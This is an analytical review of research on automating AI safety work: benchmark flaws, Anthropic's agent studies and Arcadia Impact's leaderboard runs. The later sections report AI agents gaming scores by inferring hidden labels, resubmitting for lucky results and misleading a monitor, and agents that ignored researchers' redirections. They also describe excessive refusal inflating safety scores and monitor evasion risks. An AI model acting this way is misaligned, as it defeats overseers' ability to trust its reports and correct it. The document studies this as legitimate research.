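Claude Fable 5 scored 60%, the highest of 19 models but well below the human estimate of 77%. With only 92 pairs, the best of 19 models would typically score about 60% by guessing. Still, Fable 5 probably has some real ability, because its score rose from 48% to 60% when it spent more effort reasoning, and from 46% to 58% in a harder version where it scored one proposal at a time.

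Models made some avoidable mistakes. They often focused on how well a proposal answered its question, despite instructions not to. When the team hid the question, models' accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs of proposals that shared a question. Swapping the order of two proposals could change a model's stated probability by up to 25 points.

Showing models some of the researchers' other preferences as worked examples helped some models but not others. The models' explanations suggest that they often learned shallow rules from these examples, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked. Unlike a Kaggle score, which doesn't depend on who is judging, a preference between proposals reflects the judge's taste as well as the quality of the work, and a model can easily learn the taste instead.

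TASTE has other limits as a grader. It measures agreement, and ten researchers could agree on a bad project. It also leaves out close decisions, where researchers would most need help.

### Scores that measure something else

Safety has plenty of benchmarks, but some of their scores are misleading. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, checked four benchmarks for AI agents in July 2026. In one of them, R-Judge, a model reads 571 records of agents at work and labels each one safe or unsafe. The main score is F1:

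F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of "unsafe" labels that are correct, and recall is the share of unsafe records that the model finds. In R-Judge, 52.7% of the records are unsafe. A program that always answers "unsafe" finds all of them, so its recall is 1 and its precision is 0.527. Its F1 is 2 × 0.527 ÷ 1.527, or 0.690.

Five of the 21 models did worse than this, scoring between 0.30 and 0.57, even though they could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. OpenAI's o3-mini recognised 97% of the safe records but scored only 0.702 because it missed many of the unsafe ones. An agent hill-climbing on F1 could overtake the five weaker models without even trying to distinguish the two kinds of record.

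This flaw is easy to fix with balanced accuracy, which averages a model's accuracy on safe and unsafe records. The program that always answers "unsafe" then scores 0.5, the same as guessing.

AgentHarm, another of the four benchmarks, measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so an agent that tries to do harm and fails counts as safe. Of the 18 models that completed three of the benchmarks, Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, had the best safety score on AgentHarm. It had the worst result on R-Judge, where it recognised only 4% of the safe records as safe. Wang and colleagues conclude that a developer can't use one safety score in place of another to choose a model. They don't conclude that either benchmark is invalid, since the two test different behaviour.

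### Safetywashing

A safety score can also rise simply because models become more capable. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) gave that name to presenting general AI progress as safety progress. They combined the results of 12 ordinary benchmarks into a single capability score for each model, then checked whether safety benchmarks ranked models in the same order. In this table, 1 means the same order, 0 no relationship and −1 the reverse order. On each safety benchmark, a higher score means a safer model.

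| Benchmark | What a high score is supposed to show | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | used in research on supervising stronger models | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | knowledge of moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | resisting attempts to get round refusals | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | not repeating the user's opinions back | −0.67 |
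| WMDP biosecurity | lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

About half of the benchmarks closely tracked capability, and the scoring formula sometimes determined whether they did. Calibration, for example, is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy on general knowledge questions. It adds calibration error to a second term that shrinks as the model becomes more accurate, so a model can improve its score without becoming better calibrated. A measure that leaves out the second term had a correlation with accuracy of only 0.20.

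A high correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark is irrelevant to safety, because some safety problems may shrink as models improve. Ren and colleagues argue that researchers should spend less time on those problems. The objection is also weaker when everyone has to work on the same model, as in a contest to remove a backdoor, because entrants can't raise their scores by switching to a more capable one. Ren and colleagues acknowledge this solution but warn that people tend to abandon such rules once a benchmark becomes popular.

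Their results came from models that are now old, and newer results are mixed. Wang and colleagues found that F1 on R-Judge correlated at 0.76 with a test of general knowledge, while the share of safe records that a model identified as safe correlated at only 0.16. So how closely a benchmark's scores track general knowledge can depend on how they are calculated.

A later review of 210 safety benchmarks, *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026), found other weaknesses. Of these benchmarks, 81% test only for risks that their designers had defined in advance, and 79% rely mainly on pass or fail rates. Only 36 distinguish between more and less serious harm. On the others, a model that gives one person instructions for a weapon could get the same score as one that makes a single rude remark.

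Li and colleagues catalogued 40 agent benchmarks, 24 of which measure only safety and not whether the agent is useful. An agent might do well on such a benchmark by refusing to do anything. Designers can fix this by also scoring ordinary tasks, as with the program that always answers "unsafe".

### Judging the work or judging how it came about

Carlsmith is more optimistic about automating safety research, partly because he thinks people can evaluate the process that produced the research as well as the output. For example, a reader can evaluate a string theory textbook by working through the physics, or by considering the reputations of the professors who wrote it and whether other physicists reviewed it. Most people can do only the second, but that is often enough.

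Evaluating an AI system's process means using how it behaves when people can check its work to predict how it will behave when they can't. Suppose researchers can grade physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not 3. They can train a model on level 1 and test it on level 2. If it does well, they have some reason to trust its answers at level 3. They can also study the model's internal computations for signs that it is trying to mislead them.

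Carlsmith also argues that much of alignment research isn't especially hard to evaluate. He divides research into three broad kinds:

- **"Number go up"** research aims to improve a clear numerical measure, as on a leaderboard.
- **Normal science** has no single score, but researchers can test ideas with experiments or check them with mathematics. Biology and physics are mostly like this.
- **Conceptual research** offers neither of these checks in time, so people have to rely on thinking and arguing. Examples include philosophy and predictions about the distant future.

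Many alignment experiments are normal science. In one of Carlsmith's examples, researchers trained models to write insecure code and found that the models then behaved badly in other ways. Others can repeat the experiment, propose an explanation and test it. Alignment researchers have some advantages over biologists, because they can examine every part of a model and run experiments at computer speed. Carlsmith thinks agents could do much of this work, including experiments on how to evaluate conceptual research.

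TASTE gives some reason for caution, because experts disagreed about its proposals even though all of them were for empirical research. But a proposal is harder to judge than a finished experiment, so the disagreement doesn't refute Carlsmith's argument.

Carlsmith's case depends more on whether good behaviour on checkable tasks carries over to uncheckable ones. Bowkis and colleagues point out that nobody can measure this directly, because that would require grading the uncheckable tasks. Success at level 2 is only indirect evidence about level 3, and Carlsmith accepts that this evidence could fail completely if a scheming model behaved well just to pass the tests. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), a study of agents working on measurable safety problems, likewise warns that its results may not extend to open-ended research.

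### Capabilities research has unscored parts too

Research on making AI more capable also involves work that Kaggle doesn't score, such as choosing projects, interpreting surprising results and deciding which ideas deserve an expensive experiment. Carlsmith finds this somewhat reassuring because companies that want to automate such work have a strong financial reason to find better ways to evaluate it, and safety researchers could use the same methods.

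Automated machine learning research already has this problem. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined 24 systems that carry out some or all of the research process, mostly in computing. Code had been released for 83% of them, but the logs or random seeds (numbers that fix a program's random choices) needed to reproduce a run had been released for only 38%. Checks that the systems' ideas were new were also reported for only 38%. Ding and colleagues treat the novelty figure as approximate because the people classifying the systems didn't always agree about it.

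Capabilities research does have an advantage in the long run. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Carlsmith's essay *Can we safely automate alignment research* argued that developers can ultimately judge capabilities by objective measures such as revenue, while people can judge alignment only by their own fallible opinions. Revenue arrives too late to help an agent choose its next experiment, but it can eventually reveal that a research programme is bad, and the company can then try something else. If developers wrongly decide that a powerful model is safe, they may not be able to correct the mistake.

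## What do agents achieve when a safety problem has a score?

Some safety problems can be scored automatically, and in 2026 Anthropic published two studies of agents working on them. In both, the agents' best methods scored well above those of human researchers, although the humans had much less chance to improve theirs. Many of the gains carried over to new tests. The main exceptions were a trial on one of Anthropic's own models, and methods that agents had developed against a single benchmark.

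### Learning from a weaker teacher

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April), Wen, Qiu and colleagues tested agents on weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of training a strong model when only a weaker model is available to label the data. The strong model should learn what the labels are meant to teach without copying the weaker model's mistakes. People may face a larger version of this problem when they supervise AI systems that know more than they do.

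The teacher was an open model with 0.5 billion parameters and the student had 4 billion. In the main task, they had to judge which of two chatbot answers people preferred. The team measured success as the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (best possible score − teacher's score)

The "best possible score" is the student's score after training on correct labels. Suppose the teacher picks the preferred answer 60% of the time, and the student would score 80% with correct labels. If the student scores 65% with only the teacher's labels, it has recovered a quarter of the gap, so the PGR is 0.25.

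Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days. The agents worked for 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. In the example above, the researchers' PGR would correspond to an accuracy of 64.6% and the agents' to 79.4%.

The nine agents each had their own workspace and working code for the human baselines, and they shared a forum and a code store. They sent their predictions to a server, which returned a score. The team also gave each agent a different and deliberately vague starting direction, such as using interpretability tools or changing the weight of some training examples. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that nine agents without these directions soon settled on similar ideas and made less progress, though they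 still reached almost three times the human score. Agents also did worse with a fixed workflow, because it kept them from running small tests before committing to a full experiment.

The human score is a baseline rather than a serious attempt to solve the problem. The two researchers only tuned known methods, while the agents started with code for those methods and worked more hours than two people could in a week.

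The agents' 0.97 is probably also somewhat too high, because the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and see the test score each time. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this in effect turned the test set into validation data. The same practice caused the dispute over the MLE-bench leaderboard. Wen and colleagues considered capping submissions, but found that a cap stopped agents from exploiting the scores only when it was as low as about ten submissions in hundreds of hours.

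### One of the agents' methods

A method called EM Posterior scored 0.78. It treats the teacher as an unreliable witness and works out how far to believe each label:

1. It asks the untrained student which answer is better, using several wordings and both orders of the two answers.
2. It estimates how reliable the teacher is on each example. The evidence includes the teacher's confidence, how stable the student's own preference is across wordings, and whether the two agree.
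3. It combines the teacher's label with the student's preference using Bayes' rule, which gives a probability that each answer is the better one.
4. It trains the student on these probabilities instead of the original labels.
5. It uses the trained student's predictions to re-estimate the teacher's reliability and recalculate the probabilities, then trains again.

Suppose the untrained student thinks there is an 80% chance that answer A is better, but the teacher chooses B. If the teacher is right about 70% of such examples, the probability that A is better is:

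(0.8 × 0.3) ÷ (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.63

So the student trains on a label that leans slightly towards A, although the teacher chose B.

A much simpler method scored 0.68, so a large part of the improvement over the human baseline didn't require a complicated method. It trains the student on the half of the examples that the teacher is most confident about, then continues with all the examples at half the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the model). Wen and colleagues say they had expected many of the agents' successful directions to fail, but they could understand all the methods and check them in far less time than inventing them would have taken.

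### Other tasks and a production model

The team then tried two of the best methods on new tasks, in which the models had to judge whether solutions to mathematics and coding problems were correct. They allowed themselves to adjust settings but not to change the methods. Anthropic gives the results:

| Method | Chat answers (original task) | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.47 |
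| Second best | not given | 0.75 | worse than the teacher's level |

The best method's 0.47 on code is still about twice the human baseline. The second method failed on code because it relies heavily on the student's opinions before training, which were much less accurate for code than for mathematics. Nobody could have seen this from the method's score on chat answers.

The researchers also tried EM Posterior on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, using Anthropic's own training system and data on which answers people find helpful. The score rose by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The method needs a student with clear preferences, and Sonnet 4's preferences on these data were too weak. In the example above, if the student were undecided between A and B, the method would give B a probability of 70%, which only repeats the teacher's label with less confidence.

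The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* says the results vanished in production. That is fair for the method tested, but the trial covered only that method and one simple way of asking the model for its preferences. Anthropic's summary calls the tested method the agents' most effective, but the full report identifies it as EM Posterior, which scored well below the best. The method that reached 0.97 may therefore never have been tested on a production model.

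### Ten alignment failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents a wider range of problems. They had the agents retrain small open models (2 to 7 billion parameters) to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour. They chose behaviours that public benchmarks already measure, partly because Bowkis and colleagues had warned about giving agents work that people can't judge reliably.

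For each behaviour, the process went like this:

1. Four agents searched the literature and wrote a shared survey of earlier methods, including a recipe for reproducing each one.
2. Five research agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, read the survey and the current leaderboard, searched the web and each chose a method to try.
3. Each agent wrote a short paper about its method before it had any results, so that it couldn't change its explanation afterwards.
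4. A monitor read the code and rejected methods that broke the rules, for example by training on benchmark data or on answers from a stronger model.
5. The agent trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU.
6. A separate program graded the model, and the agent posted the result and the code for the others to use.

The agents repeated steps 2 to 6 until they stopped improving, for up to 48 hours. Each agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, so five agents cost at most about $960 for each behaviour.

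The score combined three to five benchmarks. For each one, the team calculated the closed fraction, which is the share of the distance to a perfect score that the new training covered:

closed fraction = (new score − old score) ÷ (1 − old score)

The overall score is the geometric mean of these fractions. With n benchmarks, that means multiplying the fractions together and taking the nth root. Here is an invented example with three benchmarks:

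| Benchmark | Old score | New score | Closed fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.20 |

The product is 0.04 and its cube root is 0.34, so the method closes 34% of the gap. If benchmark C had stayed at 0.20, its closed fraction would be 0, which would make the product and the overall score 0 too. An ordinary average would still be 0.35. The team also gave a score of zero to any method that lowered a benchmark score. An agent therefore couldn't succeed by improving only the easiest benchmark.

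Chen and colleagues report these results for the best method on each behaviour:

| Failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | exploits a scoring rule instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | states what it knows to be false when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | obeys instructions hidden in the data it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | helps with a harmful request in disguise | 67% |
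| Social bias | lets a person's demographic group affect what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | reveals personal information where it shouldn't | 57% |
| Power seeking | takes harmful or secretive actions for advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

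These percentages don't show which behaviours are easiest to fix in general, because the benchmarks and target models differ. The lowest figure, 26% for sycophancy, combines very different results on three benchmarks. The winning method closed 68% of the gap on one and 33% on another, but much less on the third.

That winning method used activation steering, which changes a model's internal activity while it writes. The agent steered the target model away from flattery, collected the probabilities it then gave to each possible next word, and trained the unsteered model to match them. For sycophancy, at least, the training method mattered much more than the data. When the team allowed only ordinary training on example answers, agents closed at most 6% of the gap, even when they could freely choose or create the examples. Adding the option to train a model to match its own probabilities raised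 this to 18.7%.

### What the improvements cost

The team rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions. But each test had only 200 or 300 questions, so it could miss a drop of up to roughly 11 to 13 points. The winning methods lowered the instruction-following score for all ten behaviours, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Although any one of these drops could be chance, a drop for all ten behaviours almost certainly reflects a real loss.

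*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, another version of the report, describes the results better because it has a narrower title and calls general ability "largely" preserved.

A model can also look safer by refusing more requests. In a larger experiment, two groups of 12 agents each spent a week trying to reduce ten kinds of harm at once, in models with 32 billion and 72 billion parameters. The team checked whether each new model refused more harmless requests than the original did. For the smaller model, the best method that passed every check scored 21.6, while one that made the model refuse too much scored 48.0. Without this check, the agents would have appeared to make more than twice as much progress. Excessive refusal was a reason for 69 of the 73 rejections.

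The two groups did still find real improvements. Every kind of harm decreased in both models, so reducing one didn't require making another worse.

### Tests the agents hadn't seen

For each behaviour, the team kept one benchmark hidden from the agents. The top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on this benchmark in all ten cases. The team then used the same benchmark to choose among the leading methods, and the improvements held when it tried the chosen methods on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

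The most demanding test was Petri, an open-source tool in which one language model invents situations that might provoke bad behaviour and talks to the model being tested. Another model then grades the result from 1 to 10, where lower is safer. Models trained with the agents' methods scored better than the untrained models for almost every behaviour and conversation length. Nobody had used Petri to choose these methods, so its results are better evidence than those from the held-out benchmark.

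For two behaviours, Chen and colleagues also ran Petri on methods from different parts of the leaderboard:

| Method tested | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom of the leaderboard | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| One tenth of the way up | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Around the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Most of the improvement came from reaching the middle of the leaderboard. For deception, the winner did no better on Petri than an average method. It closed 82% of the gap on the benchmarks, but only about 28% of the gap between the untrained model's Petri score and a perfect 1. For prompt injection, the two figures were much closer, at 79% on the benchmarks and 86% on Petri. With only four methods for each behaviour, we can't tell whether moving further up the leaderboard has stopped helping or just helps slowly.

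Another experiment shows that a higher score can come with worse behaviour. The team told agents to use only methods that a language-model judge considered sufficiently surprising. For sycophancy, this raised the best score from 23% to 34%, but the highest-scoring model did worse in Petri than the best model from the unrestricted runs, and hardly better than the untrained model. For power seeking, the model trained with the surprising method matched the unrestricted one's score and behaved far more safely in Petri.

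### Training against one benchmark

Gains carried over much less well to related benchmarks when agents had only one benchmark to improve. One team of agents worked on a single prompt injection benchmark and closed 71% of the gap. The same method closed 2% of the gap on one related benchmark and worsened the result on another (−12%).

Chen and colleagues repeated the test with jailbreaks. Three teams of eight agents each worked on a different benchmark, and all three made progress:

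| Benchmark the team worked on | Gap closed by the median agent's best method |
|---|---|
| HarmBench | 69.3% |
| JailbreakBench | 24.2% |
| StrongREJECT | 79.2% |

The average score hardly changed on the tests that each team hadn't worked on. These tests included one for excessive refusal, so the average doesn't measure resistance to jailbreaks alone. But even among the jailbreak benchmarks, success on one didn't reliably bring success on the others.

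A safety leaderboard based on just one of the three jailbreak benchmarks could reward methods with little general value, even though the three are supposed to measure much the same thing. This matters less on Kaggle, because a company that runs a contest usually wants good predictions on that particular kind of data. A safety researcher wants a model to resist attacks that aren't in any benchmark yet.

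### A second trial on a production model

Anthropic's second attempt to use agents on one of its own models went better. The team gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, the agent tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best set had about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the safety gap in Petri, compared with 72% for the released model.

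In April, researchers had tried to transfer a method from small models to a large one. This time the agent worked directly on the large model and could discard whatever didn't work there. That may explain the better result, although the problem was also different.

The near tie doesn't mean that the two models are almost equally safe. The agent was trying to improve its Petri score directly, so Petri was no longer an independent test. Petri also measured only the ten behaviours, while the released model's training had to serve many other purposes. The team didn't check whether the improvements would last through further reinforcement learning on other tasks.

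### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues paid 28 safety researchers $150 an hour to propose methods for the same benchmarks. All had worked in the field for at least a year (2.5 years on average) and had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They could spend up to eight hours on each idea, and submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. Chen's team wrote the code for each idea, trained the target model three times and graded the results by the same rules as the agents' methods. Grading this way avoided the disagreements among expert judges that had complicated TASTE.

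The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the human researchers never saw a score and could not revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it is probably partly due to luck. A much bigger advantage is that the agents could learn from each failed attempt.

The scoring rules were especially hard on people with only one attempt. An idea scored zero if it failed to improve even one benchmark or if it damaged the model's general ability too much. On three of the seven failures, every human idea scored zero. The only human idea for power seeking would have scored 23% if it had passed the ability check, and a researcher who could see that result might have fixed the problem in an afternoon. On the four failures where a human idea scored above zero, agents took 8.6 hours on average to beat the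 best one.

Anthropic makes the difference look larger in its summary, where it reports that agents closed 85% of the gap for deception and human researchers closed 20%. The 85% averages the best methods from several runs, while the 20% averages all six human ideas. According to the same summary, the agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal.

The two best methods for deception also shared an idea, which was to train the model to give the same answer under pressure as it gave to a neutral question. The human researcher focused the training on cases where the model gave in. The agent added pairs of examples that differed only in whether they contained a true or a false statement, so that the model wouldn't learn to contradict everything it read. In this case, the agents' advantage probably came from testing and refining an idea that an experienced person had also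 had.

Chen and colleagues agree that this was not a direct comparison. They suggest that people build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine the results. Their study is good evidence that agents can find useful methods quickly and cheaply, but it doesn't show that they would beat researchers who had the same feedback and number of attempts.

### Did past work help?

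The team also used the human ideas as starting points. In 30 new runs, the agents had to try one researcher's idea before moving on to others. They did about as well as agents that chose their own direction in 30 other runs. Giving five agents five different human ideas for preventing jailbreaks didn't help either. The agents tried more varied methods at first, but the difference had disappeared after about 20 attempts.

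The experiment shows only that one more idea from an experienced researcher added little to everything the agents could already read. It didn't test whether agents can do without past human work, because all the runs began with a survey of the same published research. The agents relied heavily on that research. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods followed one published technique, and for power seeking, 95% used an established way of training models on pairs of better and worse answers. Claude had probably also learned about many of these methods in pretraining.

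A separate experiment on sycophancy removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered:

| What the agents could use | Gap closed in the first 150 graded attempts |
|---|---|
| Everything | 23.3% |
| No shared forum or leaderboard | 17.1% |
| A survey written beforehand, but no internet | 29.4% |
| Neither a survey nor the internet | 20.7% |

The survey appears to add almost nine points when agents have no internet access, and the forum and leaderboard together appear to add about six. These figures are weak evidence because each comes from a single run, and Chen and colleagues found that repeating a run under the same conditions changed the result by more than the differences in the table. Chance probably explains why the agents without internet access beat those with everything.

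The results for the survey fit those for MLE-InsightForge but add little to that evidence. The MLE-InsightForge experiment was much larger, and advice from past contests helped its agents. Neither of Anthropic's studies compared agents with and without a record of solved safety problems. The forum was the closest thing to such a record, since it gave agents methods with their code and scores, but these all came from the same problem and run.

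### Gaming the score

In both studies, some agents tried to raise their scores without solving the problem. In the April study, they found patterns in the mathematics and coding data that revealed many of the answers without the teacher. Some tried many random seeds and kept the luckiest result, and some used changes in their score to work out hidden labels. The researchers hadn't predicted any of this. They corrected the set-up several times, but the agents found new shortcuts. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the entries that used them.

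Some of the shortcuts also worked on the team's harder, held-out mathematics and coding questions, because those questions contained the same patterns. A held-out test therefore doesn't always expose a shortcut. The team recommends testing methods on entirely new data sets, as it did when it moved two methods from chat answers to mathematics and code.

In August, the monitors found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%, and the team excluded them. Some involved more than one kind:

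| Kind of cheating | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Resubmitting the same model in the hope of a luckier score | 26 |
| Creating training data that imitated a benchmark | 10 |
| Misleading the reviewer about a forbidden plan | 8 |

One agent described resubmission as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Only one of the 39 attempts to cheat reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became a winning method, so cheating doesn't explain the main results.

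The 2.4% figure includes only the cheating that the monitors caught. The monitors relied partly on the agents' written reasoning, where Claude Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal what it is doing. Chen and colleagues warn that an agent that tried harder to hide its cheating could be more difficult to catch.

### Chasing first place

Arcadia Impact's *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, posted on LessWrong in August 2026, describes much worse behaviour. It covers three projects by the organisation's alignment team. In each, four to six Claude agents worked for about 16 hours and made a couple of hundred submissions. The agents could read one another's work, and a leaderboard ranked every submission by its score on a held-out test.

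The team also paused copies of the agents and asked them what their goal was and whether they would act differently without a competition. Another model compared the answers and the agents' behaviour with what the researchers wanted. The agents could lie, but many were surprisingly frank.

The first project was to teach a model combinations of concepts, such as a colour, an animal and a shape that belong together. Scores rose steadily, and the researcher in charge thought all the agents had done useful work. The questions revealed that one agent had stopped its own experiment to copy a competitor, and another had started optimising directly against the held-out test. A third had decided that score differences were mostly noise and submitted more than ten nearly identical versions, hoping for a lucky result. It said it would have stopped much earlier without the leaderboard. The project still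 produced good work, but the rising scores had hidden these problems from an expert who knew the task well.

In the second project, agents had to plant a backdoor that would survive further training. They reached the maximum score almost at once, then designed harder tests and used these to improve their methods, which eventually worked. When the team repeated the project, the agents did much the same. Arcadia Impact calls this by far its most successful run and says its best runs are generally those in which agents don't prioritise climbing a score. That observation comes from a small number of projects, and it doesn't mean that agents work better without measurement, since these agents made progress by building better tests.

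The third project had no clear measure of success. Agents had to gather evidence for a blog post arguing that Claude was influencing the opinions of AI safety researchers, and language models scored the drafts. The agents soon noticed that the same text could score 5.75 one time and 3.0 another. They began resubmitting identical drafts in the hope of a lucky score, and after about 150 submissions the post had barely changed.

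The researchers tried to stop this by asking the agents to try something new, changing how much each part of the score counted, and supplying a draft by a human researcher. Each time, the agents briefly tried to adapt and then went back to resubmitting. They followed their original instruction, which was to maximise the score, rather than the later requests.

Arcadia Impact acknowledges that the task may have encouraged bad behaviour, because it fixed the blog post's conclusion before the agents had looked at any evidence. But a second run with a different Claude model had the same problem. In that run, one agent restarted with no memory of the competition and began collecting data from a research forum, the kind of work the team had wanted. After it lost first place on the leaderboard, it went back to trying to raise its score.

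## What do safety agents lack without a record, and could one be built?

Kaggle's record gives agents solutions to imitate, graders to train against, human scores to compare themselves with, and a history of which gains lasted. Safety agents have only partial substitutes. Researchers disagree about which of these four matters most, so they also disagree about what kind of record would be worth building.

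### The four missing parts

Agents without a library of solved problems can write one from published research, as they did in the survey that opened Anthropic's August study. Chen and colleagues had agents record each method's main idea, when it should help and how to reproduce it. One entry explains how to change a model's behaviour without damaging its other abilities, by freezing a copy of the original model and using it to score what the new model writes during training.

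These entries resemble Kaggle writeups without the ranking. Researchers test their methods on different models and data, so an agent often can't tell which of two methods is better until it tries both. This is a small problem for sycophancy, where there are many papers and an attempt takes half an hour. It is a bigger problem for controlling untrustworthy models or using AI systems to supervise one another, where no contest seems to rank methods on a shared test. Developers who want to train a model for safety research also lack high-scoring attempts for it to imitate. MLExpert, the small model trained on Kaggle tasks, improved more from imitating such attempts than from reinforcement learning.

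If a problem has no grader, agents must seek the approval of a person or another language model, which is how Arcadia Impact's agents ended up resubmitting the same blog post. Chen and colleagues point out that some failures have no benchmark because they are new, or because they were too minor in weaker models to justify one. Rare failures are especially hard to grade. The benchmarks in the August study average about 200 test examples. If a model does something dangerous once in 10,000 conversations, a test of that size will miss it 98% of the time, so an agent couldn't tell whether a fix had worked. Failures that appear only after days of work are also hard to grade, because every measurement takes days.

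Graders also become less useful as models improve, so a safety record will need new tasks. Chen and colleagues used a benchmark only if the untrained model scored between 0.05 and 0.9 on it, because a score in that range leaves room for improvement and suggests that the model can do the task at all. Partly for this reason, they had to use different models for different failures.

An agent can hill-climb without human scores because it only needs to know whether its latest score beats the previous one. Human scores are needed to judge whether the result is any good. The best method for sycophancy closed 26% of the gap to a perfect score, which is hard to judge because a perfect score may be impossible and no large group of researchers has tried the same task. Chen and colleagues had to pay up to $36,000 for their own comparison, which covered 30 ideas. The Jigsaw contest offered $100,000 and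 attracted more than 2,000 ranked entrants.

Existing human scores can also be misleading. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?*, a 2026 survey of benchmarks, notes that the 32-hour human result on one test of research engineering comes from four separate attempts. One person working for 32 hours might have done better or worse. This matters most to developers deciding whether agents can take over work that people do now.

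Finally, safety agents lack a history of later checks on earlier results. They usually have only the tests available during their run. Other researchers adopted Muon, an optimizer from the NanoGPT speedrun, for much larger models, which is better evidence of its value than its original speedrun record. Later checks matter most for training methods and defences, because further training may undo an improvement and attackers may find a way round a defence. TrojAI, for example, ran a second test on backdoor detectors that had perfect scores.

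### Three views of what matters most

The best evidence that past solutions matter is MLE-InsightForge, whose advice from solved Kaggle contests helped agents in other contests. Safety agents have no comparable collection. If past solutions do matter, safety agents start behind engineering agents running on the same model, and somebody should collect solved safety problems before expecting too much from automation. However, models may already know most of the methods from pretraining. In the August study, starting from an experienced researcher's idea didn't help, although all the agents could read the same literature.

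Wen and colleagues emphasize graders more. They argue that the main bottleneck in alignment research is moving to "designing evals", meaning finding measures that agents can improve without overfitting. The August study gives this view some support. Its rules banned the agents from copying a stronger model, and 74% of their methods used text that the target model had written itself. The agent that trained an early Claude Opus 4.8 used about 2,400 examples, while Tülu 3, a published recipe for training open models, uses roughly 300,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The comparison favours the agent, because it was working on just ten behaviours and the model had already had some alignment training, but it suggests that a useful score can make up for having few examples.

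But good graders are hard to build. For the April study, Wen and colleagues balanced correct and incorrect solutions at every difficulty level of their coding questions, so difficulty wouldn't reveal the answer. They also took solutions from several language models, so no single model's style would dominate. But the agents grouped the solutions by which model had probably written them, then worked out which groups contained more mistakes.

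Agents aren't yet reliable at designing graders. *EvalResearchBench* (2026) had models build evaluations and measured how well the results agreed with a reference panel, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning evaluation scored 61 on the targets used in development but only 25 on sealed ones. Its coding evaluation scored about zero overall. Choosing public tasks at random, with a quota for each domain, was a strong baseline, especially in coding. *EvalResearchBench* attributes this to the knowledge of task design that people had already put into those tasks and their graders. So even if a good grader is enough, agents may need a record of good graders to learn from.

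There is also a case that much of safety research is ordinary machine learning, so skill learned on Kaggle should carry over. One of the agents' methods from April, Overlap Density, illustrates this. It decides which of the weak teacher's labels to trust as follows:

1. It uses the strong model to turn each training example into a list of numbers.
2. It trains a simple classifier on some of the examples and checks whether it can predict the teacher's labels on the others.
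3. It checks whether similar examples have the same label.
4. It favours examples that have many close neighbours and about which the teacher is moderately uncertain.
5. It combines these signals into a score, keeps the top half of the examples and trains the strong model on them.

An experienced Kaggle entrant would recognise almost every step of this idea, though Wen and colleagues call it "alien". The method scored 0.75, compared with 0.23 for the best human baseline. But an agent can know the techniques without knowing what to measure or when to distrust a result, and here the score supplied with the task settled both questions.

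The three views make different predictions:

| View | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Past solutions matter | Lessons from solved safety problems help with other safety problems more than general advice of the same length does | Both kinds of advice help equally, or neither helps |
| A good grader is enough | Agents make quick progress on any well-graded problem, even one with almost no literature | Agents stall on such a problem, or their gains vanish on independent tests |
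| Kaggle skill carries over | Training on Kaggle tasks alone improves results on safety tasks | The training helps only on Kaggle, or the resulting safety methods fail independent tests |

One experiment could test all of these. Researchers could give two versions of a model, one of them trained on Kaggle tasks, new safety problems that have good graders but little literature. In half the runs, the agents would get lessons from solved safety problems, and in the other half they would get general advice. The final comparison would use tests the agents had never seen. The experiment should be affordable with small models and half-hour training runs, as in the August study.

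### Is the gap between graded and open-ended work growing?

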